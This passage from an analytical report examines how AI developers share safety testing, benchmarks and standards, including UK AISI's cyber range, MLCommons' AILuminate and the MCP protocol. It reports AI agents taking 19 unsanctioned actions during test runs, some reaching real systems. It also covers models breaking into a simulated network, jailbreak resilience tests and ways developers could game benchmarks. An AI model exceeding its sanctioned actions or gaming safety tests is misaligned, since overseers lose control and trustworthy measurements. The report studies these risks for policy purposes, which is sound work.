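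In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers gave it stronger defences and did not deliberately include a way to break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

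All three models come from OpenAI, so the Zero Energy results don't yet compare rival developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models. The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. If the institute corrects the mistake before it tests Anthropic's or Google's models, it will have to retest OpenAI's for a fair comparison.

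A typical successful run of the test cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, all 23 successful runs together cost less than $7,000. The main expense is the expertise needed to build a realistic network, for which UK AISI had help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Once the range exists, testing another company's model adds little cost, which is the main economic argument for a shared tester.

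CAISI has developed a common test through a private partner. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, wrote 600 questions on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. It tried them on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models typically got half right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. That makes the scores more reliable, but a rival that reads the scores can't repeat the test to see where its own model went wrong.

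### Inspect, a shared testing tool

UK AISI released Inspect, a free software package for testing AI models, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a scorer that marks the result. For example, the tasks might be 100 files with hidden security flaws. The procedure might let the model run programs for an hour, and the scorer would check whether the model had found each flaw. A tester can switch from Claude to Gemini by changing only the model's name.

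Such software could have prevented some of the trouble in the 2025 exchange, when Anthropic's tools handled OpenAI's reasoning models badly. But comparisons made with shared software can still be unfair, because a model may do better with instructions written in the style its developer uses, or with more time to work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's testing tools. METR, which tests models from several developers, moved its tests to Inspect in early 2026. With these tools, a non-profit can write a test for one company's model and run it on another's with little extra work.

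Inspect makes other people's findings easier to use, though it contains no findings about any company's models. When someone publishes a test in Inspect's format, a developer can run it on an unreleased model the same day without telling anyone the score. This doesn't work for tests that are too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about growing viruses.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with an average grant of about £450,000 and a maximum of £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

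Anthropic supported the fund from the start, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the project's website also lists Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which didn't give an amount for Microsoft. So outsiders can't work out how much the companies gave in total, as with the AI Safety Fund.

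OpenAI's contribution was worth $7.5 million, about a fifth of the first round. At the same exchange rate, the whole round came to about $36 million, three times what the AISF has collected since 2023. The average company gave the AISF less than $3 million, so OpenAI's contribution was at least two and a half times as large.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million for outside research whose benefits it can't keep to itself. This is evidence against the idea that the AISF is small only because companies prefer research in their own laboratories. OpenAI said that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe, and that it wanted to support conceptual work that people can pursue outside frontier developers. That choice fits the prediction that rivals cooperate more readily on basic research.

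Donors to the Alignment Project also get two benefits that the AISF can't offer as easily. Public money pays for part of the research, so each company's donation supports a larger programme. The donor may also earn goodwill from a government that could one day regulate it. We can't tell from OpenAI's gift how much each motive mattered. If companies kept giving after the government reduced its share, research would look like the stronger motive.

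### What a rival learns

When UK AISI publishes a result, every developer learns what a competitor's model can do, and sometimes how quickly. Anthropic's staff can read that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. They learn how fast OpenAI is improving and which abilities to look for in their own models, but nothing about how OpenAI trained its models.

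Public scores could intensify a race, because a company that learns it is behind may hurry. But secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so public scores could also help rivals hold back, provided the institute tests models early and publishes promptly.

When an institute finds a particular weakness in a model, it usually tells only that model's developer. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer, that together could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and described them publicly that September. Until a company discloses a flaw, its rivals benefit from the finding only if the institute tries the same attack on their models.

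The developer may also release a model before fixing every weakness. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of a House of Lords debate, one member said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their launch, yet Anthropic went ahead with the release. The member's account shows that a company warned in private still decides whether to release, but it doesn't establish how serious the remaining weaknesses were or whether Anthropic had fixed some of them.

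Government institutes can pass general lessons to every developer without exposing any company's secrets. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in 122 test runs in late July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting harm, but some of the agents had reached real systems. Because models from two companies were involved, other developers had good reason to check their own test environments instead of blaming one company's training methods. In October the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

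The institute can also combine data from different companies. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Anthropic to warn that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research in 2027. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, an average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Claude does most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision.

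These two figures measure different things, so they don't show which company is further ahead. Many of the letter's figures come from the companies' own assessments, and Anthropic had already published the 26%, so the intermediary added less new information than it might seem. It plans to use what it learned to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring powerful models and making automated research more transparent.

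### The limits of voluntary testing

UK AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, and the events of September 2026 showed that even a willing company may hold back if another government asks it to. Two American companies testing each other's models would not have needed permission to share them abroad, so in this case going through the institute added an obstacle that direct cooperation might have avoided.

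CAISI has more direct access to the American developers, but its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and some planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) doubt that CAISI can keep up with the testing. A small staff has to choose between examining one model closely and giving several models the same basic test. Giving them the same test produces better comparisons but is more likely to miss an unusual danger.

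The US center's mandate is also unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. According to the Associated Press, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the connection would bring more money. A company therefore can't be sure that the people who receive its information today will decide how the government uses it next year.

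That uncertainty affects what companies are willing to reveal. Suppose a developer values a private warning about its model at $2 million, because it can repair the fault before release. If the government used the same finding to delay the model, the developer would lose $50 million. It gains from voluntary testing only if it thinks such a delay is less than 4% likely. An institute with the power to stop releases could therefore receive less information than one that can only advise. Narayan has defended Britain's voluntary system but hasn't ruled out a law.

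### The EU's compulsory requests

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe. The Commission can legally require a developer to supply technical documents, test results and other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can examine the model itself through an API or its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

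| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Main source of information | Tests before and after release | Tests, mostly before release | Documents and answers from developers, then tests if needed |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

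A developer can't avoid these requests by staying out of a group. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but it still has to answer the Commission. This removes one kind of free-riding, since every company in the market has to supply information.

However, less of that information is likely to reach rivals, because the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and they collect information mainly to enforce the law, not to help companies learn from one another. The AI Office could turn repeated problems into general guidance, as UK AISI does. But a company facing a possible fine has a reason to answer only the questions it is asked, while one working voluntarily with UK AISI can raise problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

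## How does an open benchmark consortium differ?

MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members, lets almost anyone help design its safety tests. Its main safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades chatbots on how often they give dangerous or illegal answers. Five of the seven leading American developers have accepted public grades, but only for models from 2024. The consortium's newer jailbreak tests focus on open models.

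### Who may join and who decides

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a group that formed in 2018 to measure how fast computers run AI software. An early suite included tasks such as labelling photographs and translating between English and German, according to MLPerf's *Press Releases*. MLCommons began in 2020 and still runs the speed tests. Like the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), it is a 501(c)(6) body. But each FMF member has a board seat, while MLCommons' board balances universities, small companies and large ones, according to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues' *AILuminate* (2025).

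Companies, academics, non-profits, governments and individuals may join MLCommons. Its *Get Involved* page lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for one with 10 to 499, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Academics and individuals pay nothing, and academics can vote. MLCommons announced higher dues from June 2025, so companies may now pay more. Even firms on US export-control lists may join, though only for open projects.

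People can work on AILuminate without joining MLCommons. The working group decided by consensus on design questions, such as which hazards to cover. Volunteers led its eight teams, and contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Consensus prevents a few large companies from outvoting everyone else, but it can also let a few objectors delay a strict rule.

### From prompt to grade

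MLCommons released a trial version of the benchmark in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers found problems in it that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version. MLCommons released that version, AILuminate v1.0, in December 2024.

The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard. Five are physical, such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, and five are non-physical, such as defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. The rules are sometimes lenient. For example, a chatbot may give medical or legal advice if it adds a suitable warning, and nobody checks whether the advice is right.

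Three paid suppliers wrote most of the prompts. The English version has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. Some prompts imitate a user who openly asks for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules. Using several reduces the risk that a judge will favour its own developer's chatbot. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many harmless answers. People check only a sample. MLCommons keeps the choice of judges secret because a developer could otherwise put the same judges inside its chatbot and block every answer they would flag.

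The score S is the share of answers that break the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

The benchmark sets S_ref to the worse score of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
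| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues publish these grading rules but no scores for actual systems, so the counts here are invented. Suppose the two best small models commit violations on 180 and 240 of the 12,000 official prompts. The reference score is the worse of the two, 240 / 12,000 = 2.0%. A chatbot with 420 violations scores 3.5%, so S* = 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75 and its grade is Fair. It would need fewer than 360 violations for Good, no more than 120 for Very Good and no more than 12 for Excellent.

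Ghosh and colleagues argue that the judges' mistakes affect grades substantially less because they affect the reference system too, but some effect remains. If 180 of the flagged answers from each system were harmless, the reference would have 60 actual violations and the chatbot 240. The true ratio would be 4, and the chatbot would deserve Poor instead of Fair. Such mistakes push every ratio towards 1, which favours the worst systems. They also prevent any chatbot from earning Excellent, since even a perfect one would have 180 flagged answers.

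### Who accepted a public grade

MLCommons tested only models already on the market, while the government institutes also test models before release. It gave priority to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as the companies of greatest public interest, and let its sponsors ask to be included. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English results for 15 systems. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons switched on a filter for their answers.

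The table shows how involved each leading American developer was. The working group's membership comes from a 2026 list, which doesn't show when people joined or how much they did.

| Developer | In the working group | Authors of the v1.0 paper | Named English grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 5 | Gemma 2 9b: Very Good; Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good |
| Meta | Yes | 3 | Two Llama 3.1 models: Good |
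| Microsoft | Yes | 0 | Phi 3.5 MoE: Very Good; Phi 3.5 Mini: Good |
| Anthropic | Yes | 0 | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet: Very Good |
| OpenAI | Yes | 0 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini: Good |
| Amazon | Yes | 0 | None |
| xAI | No | 0 | None |

MLCommons chose the models together with the vendors and lets companies opt out, so the five companies with grades at least accepted publication. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and the chip maker Nvidia, that qualified but do not appear in the results. Each company had either forbidden benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out its results.

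Nvidia's absence is surprising, because the first author of the v1.0 paper and two of her co-authors worked there. Helping to write the test evidently didn't commit a company to publishing its score. A consortium that depends on companies' goodwill may have to allow this. FAR.AI, by contrast, published named results for xAI's Grok 4.5 and three rival models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

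Another concern is that Google could influence the benchmark in its own favour, since MLCommons' president at the launch, Peter Mattson, was a Google employee. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that an open process defines the tests, and that outside suppliers write the prompts. The grades show no obvious favouritism towards Google, whose flagship model got a lower grade than either Anthropic model.

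### The jailbreak benchmark and the versions of 2026

In 2025 MLCommons began a second benchmark, which measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. Testers give the model plain harmful prompts, then disguise the same prompts with known jailbreaks, such as role-play. The resilience gap is the drop in the share of safe answers. If a model answers safely 90% of the time without the jailbreaks and 75% with them, its gap is 15 percentage points.

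In the first version of the jailbreak benchmark, 29 of the 39 systems dropped by one grade under attack and six dropped by two, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, as it does for any benchmark still in development, so customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer chatbot and no developer risked embarrassment.

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 and covered eight open models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Eight models are too few to show whether they were robust, misunderstood the disguised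 prompts, or recognised a jailbreak's style and refused without considering the request.

Researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the authors, but the test didn't include closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT. These companies therefore helped build a measure that doesn't yet apply to the products with which most leading developers compete.

By May 2026, MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models across all versions of AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It was also developing tests for agents. In a trial of the Chinese safety test, it graded 15 systems without naming them.

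### Does open membership work as predicted?

Theory predicts that a consortium with open membership will be large, receive modest contributions from each member, and have room for small firms and academics. MLCommons fits the prediction about size, with more than 20 times as many members as the FMF. Its AILuminate working group has drawn people from more than 80 organisations, including start-ups, universities and the six FMF members.

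The author list of the v1.0 paper also supports the other two predictions. About a third of its 102 names have a university affiliation. Google supplied five authors, Meta three, and the other five leading developers none, so the seven together supplied only 8%. Authorship is a rough measure because it doesn't show hours worked and leaves out OpenAI's contribution, which appears only as thanks to one employee in the acknowledgements. MLCommons paid non-members to do much of the heaviest work, with suppliers writing the prompts and two more companies labeling answers.

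Dues of $90,000 are less than a fifth of the $500,000 that each FMF member may pay, but they aren't small for a benchmark consortium. SPEC, which runs benchmarks for computer systems, charges $9,500 a year for membership of its Open Systems Group.

The dues are also poor evidence of what companies would pay for safety. A hardware company must be a member to submit results to the main MLPerf speed tests, while the safety group is open to people who pay nothing. Dues from companies interested in speed may therefore help support an organisation whose safety work others can use for free. AILuminate also has its own sponsors, but the consortium's page about the benchmark doesn't give the amounts.

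MLCommons restricts one benefit, the use of its name. Anyone can download its testing software and a sample of the prompts, so these tools are a public good. But a developer can advertise an official MLCommons grade only after taking the official test and accepting its rules, and MLCommons can withhold the use of its name from companies that break them.

Open membership may also have affected what the consortium works on. AILuminate sets a minimum standard that many different organisations could accept, and it covers ordinary chatbots answering single questions. The FMF's small group works on narrower and more dangerous subjects, such as expert hacking and biological weapons. An open group can agree on a basic test more easily than it can handle information that members can't safely publish.

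### Can developers train for the test?

A developer could train a chatbot on the practice prompts and raise its grade without making it much safer. MLCommons' main defence is its hidden set of 12,000 prompts. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can add later to check whether a chatbot does suspiciously worse on them. After an official test, a developer receives only the grades, not the prompts its chatbot failed. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a chatbot to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and can permanently ban those that break its rules.

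These defences have gaps. To test a model through its API, MLCommons has to send the hidden prompts to the company's servers, where the company could record them. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in training data. It also argues that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat, but a company trying to win a customer this year may care more about its next grade.

Hiding the prompts also prevents memorising better than it prevents rehearsal. The practice and official sets come from the same pool, and developers can run a practice test with the same secret judges. A company could keep adjusting its chatbot until it did well on that kind of question, without ever seeing an official one. This would serve the benchmark's purpose if the changes also made the chatbot safer for real users, but the grade would be misleading if they only taught it to recognise a supplier's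 style of writing.

A tenth of the practice prompts are public under a licence that allows almost any reuse. The 1,200 plain prompts in the first jailbreak benchmark came from that public sample. A model trained on those prompts would have looked safer before the attack than it was, which could have made its resilience gap too large.

### Is the test too easy?

AILuminate's relative scale guarantees that at least two small open models get a grade of Good or better, however unsafe they are. MLCommons replies that the reference should improve as open models do, which raises the standard for everyone. It adds that the threshold for Excellent is fixed at a level current systems can't reach.

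The choice of reference still made the 2024 grades more generous. Google's Gemma 2 9b was small enough to be a reference model and got Very Good, so it must have had no more than half as many violations as the model actually used. If Gemma had been the reference, every ratio would have at least doubled, and a chatbot rated Good with a ratio of 0.8 would have fallen to Fair or lower.

The Chinese trial shows how lenient a relative scale can become. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system could be rated Good on weapons of mass destruction even if the judges flagged 89% of its answers. No system could be rated Poor, because the judges would have had to flag more than 100% of its answers. This was a draft, and the judges were probably flagging many harmless answers, but a fixed limit would have exposed the problem immediately.

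The questions may be too easy as well. In an early study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to each model's replies, which raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* criticises AILuminate and similar benchmarks for testing only one question at a time. In Cisco's tests, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with a single message and 73% over a longer conversation, though some other models resisted attacks better in longer conversations. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to stress such weaknesses.

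MLCommons acknowledged this limit in the v1.0 paper and promised to test longer conversations in future versions. The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark still uses single messages and leaves out agents, which are now the main product OpenAI and Anthropic compete on.

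## Why did rivals agree on technical standards more readily than on safety?

Competing AI developers have agreed unusually fast on how agents connect to other software. OpenAI and Google both backed Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) within five months of its release, while members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took 20 months from its founding to reach their agreement on warnings. A company gains from using the same protocol as its rivals, so it has little reason to drop it later, but it may gain from leaving promised safety work to others. Some safety tasks also reward companies for doing the same as their rivals, however, and even a successful protocol needs upkeep that each user would rather leave to someone else.

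### How Anthropic's protocol became a common one

AI agents need access to other software to do their work, such as a calendar to arrange a meeting or the code to fix a program. Before MCP, each model needed separate connecting software for each service. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* explains that n models and m services could therefore need up to n × m connectors. A common protocol needs only about n + m, which for five models and 1,000 services reduces the number from 5,000 to 1,005.

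Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as free, open-source software on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The owner of a service sets up an MCP server, a program that offers data or functions in a standard form, and any AI product with an MCP client can use it. If a shop puts its product list on an MCP server so that Claude can look up prices, ChatGPT can later use the same server with no extra work by the shop. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and the first adopters included the payments company Block.

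OpenAI's Sam Altman announced support for Anthropic's MCP on 26 March 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025), OpenAI started with its toolkit for building agents and planned to extend support to ChatGPT's desktop app and its API over the following months. About two weeks later, Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, called MCP "a good protocol" and promised to support it in Gemini, as Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reported.

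On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving agents instructions about a project. The transfer did not change how MCP's maintainers make decisions, and David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators at Anthropic, was still a lead maintainer in July 2026.

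The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) to 305 by 22 October, according to a later announcement from the foundation. Anthropic counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the two main MCP software kits in December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) reported almost half a billion for all the leading kits in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. The second figure may cover more kits, and the number of users is much smaller because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Requests to MCP tools from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). ChatGPT's use in January may have been very small, but all these figures clearly show growth.

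### How much faster was it?

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's release, 25 November 2024 | OpenAI's support, 26 March 2025 | 121 days |
| MCP's release, 25 November 2024 | Google's support, by 10 April 2025 | At most 136 days |
| MCP's release, 25 November 2024 | Joint foundation, 9 December 2025 | 379 days |
| Start of work on the FMF agreement, about early 2024 | Announcement, 28 March 2025 | About a year |
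| FMF's founding, 26 July 2023 | Announcement, 28 March 2025 | 611 days |

OpenAI backed MCP two days before the FMF announced its safety agreement. But the time from the FMF's founding to that agreement was five times as long as the time from MCP's release to OpenAI's backing.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. OpenAI could adopt MCP without asking anyone, while the FMF's members had to negotiate a contract that suited them all and had other work to do after founding the forum. The joint foundation is a closer match for the FMF agreement. The companies set it up 379 days after MCP's release, about as long as the FMF's members spent on their agreement. But the rivals had been using MCP for months by then, and a company can't receive confidential warnings until somebody agrees to send them.

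MCP is also an unusually successful standard. Its four months to adoption can't show how quickly a typical proposal spreads, because protocols that rivals ignore have no adoption time to include in the comparison.

### Why matching a rival can pay

A telephone is more useful when more people own one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) called such benefits network externalities, now usually known as network effects. They can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software, which makes it more useful to its owners. MCP has indirect network effects. As more AI products support it, companies have more reason to build servers, and each product can then connect to more services.

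Firms don't always want to share a network, however. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms sell products that differ only in the size of their networks. A firm's price is

p = A + v(y) − z

where A is the most that any customer would pay without a network, v(y) is the added value of a network with y users, and z is the total sales of all the firms. In the version below, production costs nothing. Each firm then ends up selling a quantity equal to its price, so its profit is the square of its sales.

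The table shows an invented example with two firms and A = 50. The network is worth 20 to each customer if it has 10 users, 46 if it has 32, 60 if it has 50 and 70 if it has 80.

| | Firm 1 (sales / profit) | Firm 2 (sales / profit) | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, equal firms | 32 / 1,024 | 32 / 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Separate networks, firm 1 dominant | 50 / 2,500 | 10 / 100 | 2,600 |
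| One shared network | 40 / 1,600 | 40 / 1,600 | 3,200 |

Equal firms both gain by making their products compatible. But if a dominant firm would lose 900 from compatibility and its rival would gain 1,500, the dominant firm will refuse to join a common standard unless the rival pays it at least 900. The dominant firm can't prevent compatibility if the rival can achieve it alone by building what Katz and Shapiro call an adapter. Honeywell did this in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's.

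In a survey of later research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and that dominant firms are especially likely to profit from it. Anthropic's decision to release MCP fits this pattern, because its consumer business was smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI's decision to adopt MCP is an exception, but other companies had already built MCP servers that OpenAI could use without Anthropic's permission. To launch a competing protocol, OpenAI would have had to ask those companies to redo much of their work.

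A standard that would benefit every company can still fail if each waits for another to start. Suppose four companies can each support a protocol at a cost of 5, and each gains 2 for every other company that supports it. If all four do, each has a net gain of 1, but a company that goes first and has no followers loses 5. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that companies will all adopt a better standard if they know that the others would benefit from following. If they are unsure, each may wait, and the industry can remain on a worse standard.

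Anthropic reduced this uncertainty by building MCP at its own expense and using it in Claude. OpenAI's support then gave Google more reason to follow.

### A standards game and a safety game

Suppose two developers have each created a protocol. Each prefers its own, but both do better if they use the same one.

| | B uses M | B uses N |
|---|---|---|
| A uses M | A gets 10, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |
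| A uses N | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 8, B gets 10 |

Once both companies use M, B gets 8 by staying and 5 by going back to N, so it stays without a contract or a penalty, even though it would have preferred A to adopt N. The same is true of A if both use N. The companies may argue about which protocol to choose, but neither wants to break the agreement afterwards.

Now suppose each developer decides whether to investigate a new danger and warn the other. Investigating and sending the warning costs the sender 6 and is worth 4 to each developer.

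| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A loses 2, B gets 4 |
| A doesn't contribute | A gets 4, B loses 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by not contributing, and the same is true for B. So neither contributes and both get 0, though each would get 2 if both contributed. If the game is repeated, they can keep contributing as long as their discount factor is at least (4 − 2) / (4 − 0) = 0.5, meaning that they value a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. The agreement on M doesn't depend on how much they value future payoffs, because B loses 3 as soon as it leaves.

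Customers also notice immediately if a developer stops supporting MCP, because their connections fail. But if a developer withholds a safety warning, its rivals may never learn that the warning existed.

The two games also give members different incentives to admit newcomers. A new MCP user makes existing servers more valuable, and the Agentic AI Foundation has admitted Chinese companies. Huawei joined in February 2026, Alibaba in August and Ant Group in October, according to the foundation's announcements. A newcomer to the FMF could leak confidential warnings, and the FMF has no Chinese members.

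Larger contributions to a shared organization don't explain why rivals agreed more readily on standards. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, puts the fee at $350,000 for each of the eight top-tier founding members, or $2.8 million in total. The FMF's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was about the same.

### When companies fight over a standard

Companies don't always settle on one protocol. Suppose that, in the first table, each developer earns 8.5 instead of 5 when A uses M and B uses N, perhaps because each already has many loyal customers. Neither would then switch, because matching its rival would earn it only 8. Together they would get 17, although either common protocol would give them 18.

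Incompatibility can also lead to lawsuits. When Katz and Shapiro wrote in 1985, video-game manufacturers such as Coleco were building adapters that let their machines run rivals' games, and the companies fought over these adapters in court as well as in the market.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol posed little challenge to MCP. Google backed MCP in April 2025, the same month it announced Agent2Agent, and transferred Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation in June. Agent2Agent lets agents from different companies find each other and pass tasks between them, while MCP connects an agent to tools and data. An agent that plans a trip might use MCP to read the traveller's calendar and Agent2Agent to ask an airline's agent for a seat. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* recommends adopting MCP first and adding Agent2Agent when a job involves several agents or organisations.

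Open Responses could be harder to agree on. OpenAI gave this format to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports. It would let an application send the same kind of request to models from different developers, but its design draws on OpenAI's API. Customers could leave OpenAI more easily, while rivals that adopted the format would have to adapt to OpenAI's choices. If Anthropic and Google prefer to keep their own formats, the companies could face the kind of standoff that MCP avoided.

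### Who pays to repair a shared protocol?

Using a common protocol is a standards game, but maintaining it can resemble the safety game, because anyone who repairs a fault pays for the work while every user benefits.

Google has paid for some of this work on MCP. In the original design, a client opened a session with one server and had to keep using that server. That worked on a single computer but became awkward when Google wanted to spread millions of requests over many machines. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes how the company's engineers led a redesign with Hugging Face and others. Since the 28 July 2026 version, each request has carried the information needed to process it, so any available server can answer.

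The result helped Google's competitors too, but Google had a large cloud business that needed it. The equivalent in the safety table would be a company gaining 7 instead of 4 from its own contribution. It would then contribute even if its rival did nothing, because 7 is more than the cost of 6.

Some of the redesign's costs fell on companies that had not sought it. It was a breaking change, meaning that existing systems had to be altered, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. A company with one small server had little need to spread requests over many machines, and some applications must now track information that the session used to hold. Katz and Shapiro point out that such uneven costs encourage free-riding, which makes firms less willing to pay for compatibility.

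Security is a harder test, since a weakness often hurts somebody other than the company that could fix it. Suppose a firm builds an MCP server for a hospital's records and protects it with a weak password. The firm saves a little work, while the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage from a break-in, so the firm has an incentive to neglect the problem. Dubach lists weak credentials and software flaws among MCP's remaining problems, though that is only one blogger's assessment.

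Companies have fixed some of these faults. The July version clarified how agents prove that they have permission to use a service. It also added a defence against attacks that trick a client into trusting the wrong login server, according to @IT. Nate Barbettini, who contributes to MCP and founded a company that sells MCP gateways, told TechTarget that his company had received many bug reports before the permission rules became clearer, so it had customers with a reason to want that repair. Faults are most likely to remain when the people they harm are not customers of anyone who can fix them.

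The economist Stephen Margolis and a co-author criticised the early literature for treating too many network effects as market failures. Margolis argues that ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. An owner that profits from a standard has a reason to maintain it. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, which made rivals less dependent on it but may also have weakened its reason to pay for maintenance. Membership fees are a contractual substitute for ownership, provided the foundation spends them on faults that no single member would fix.

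### Safety work that rewards matching

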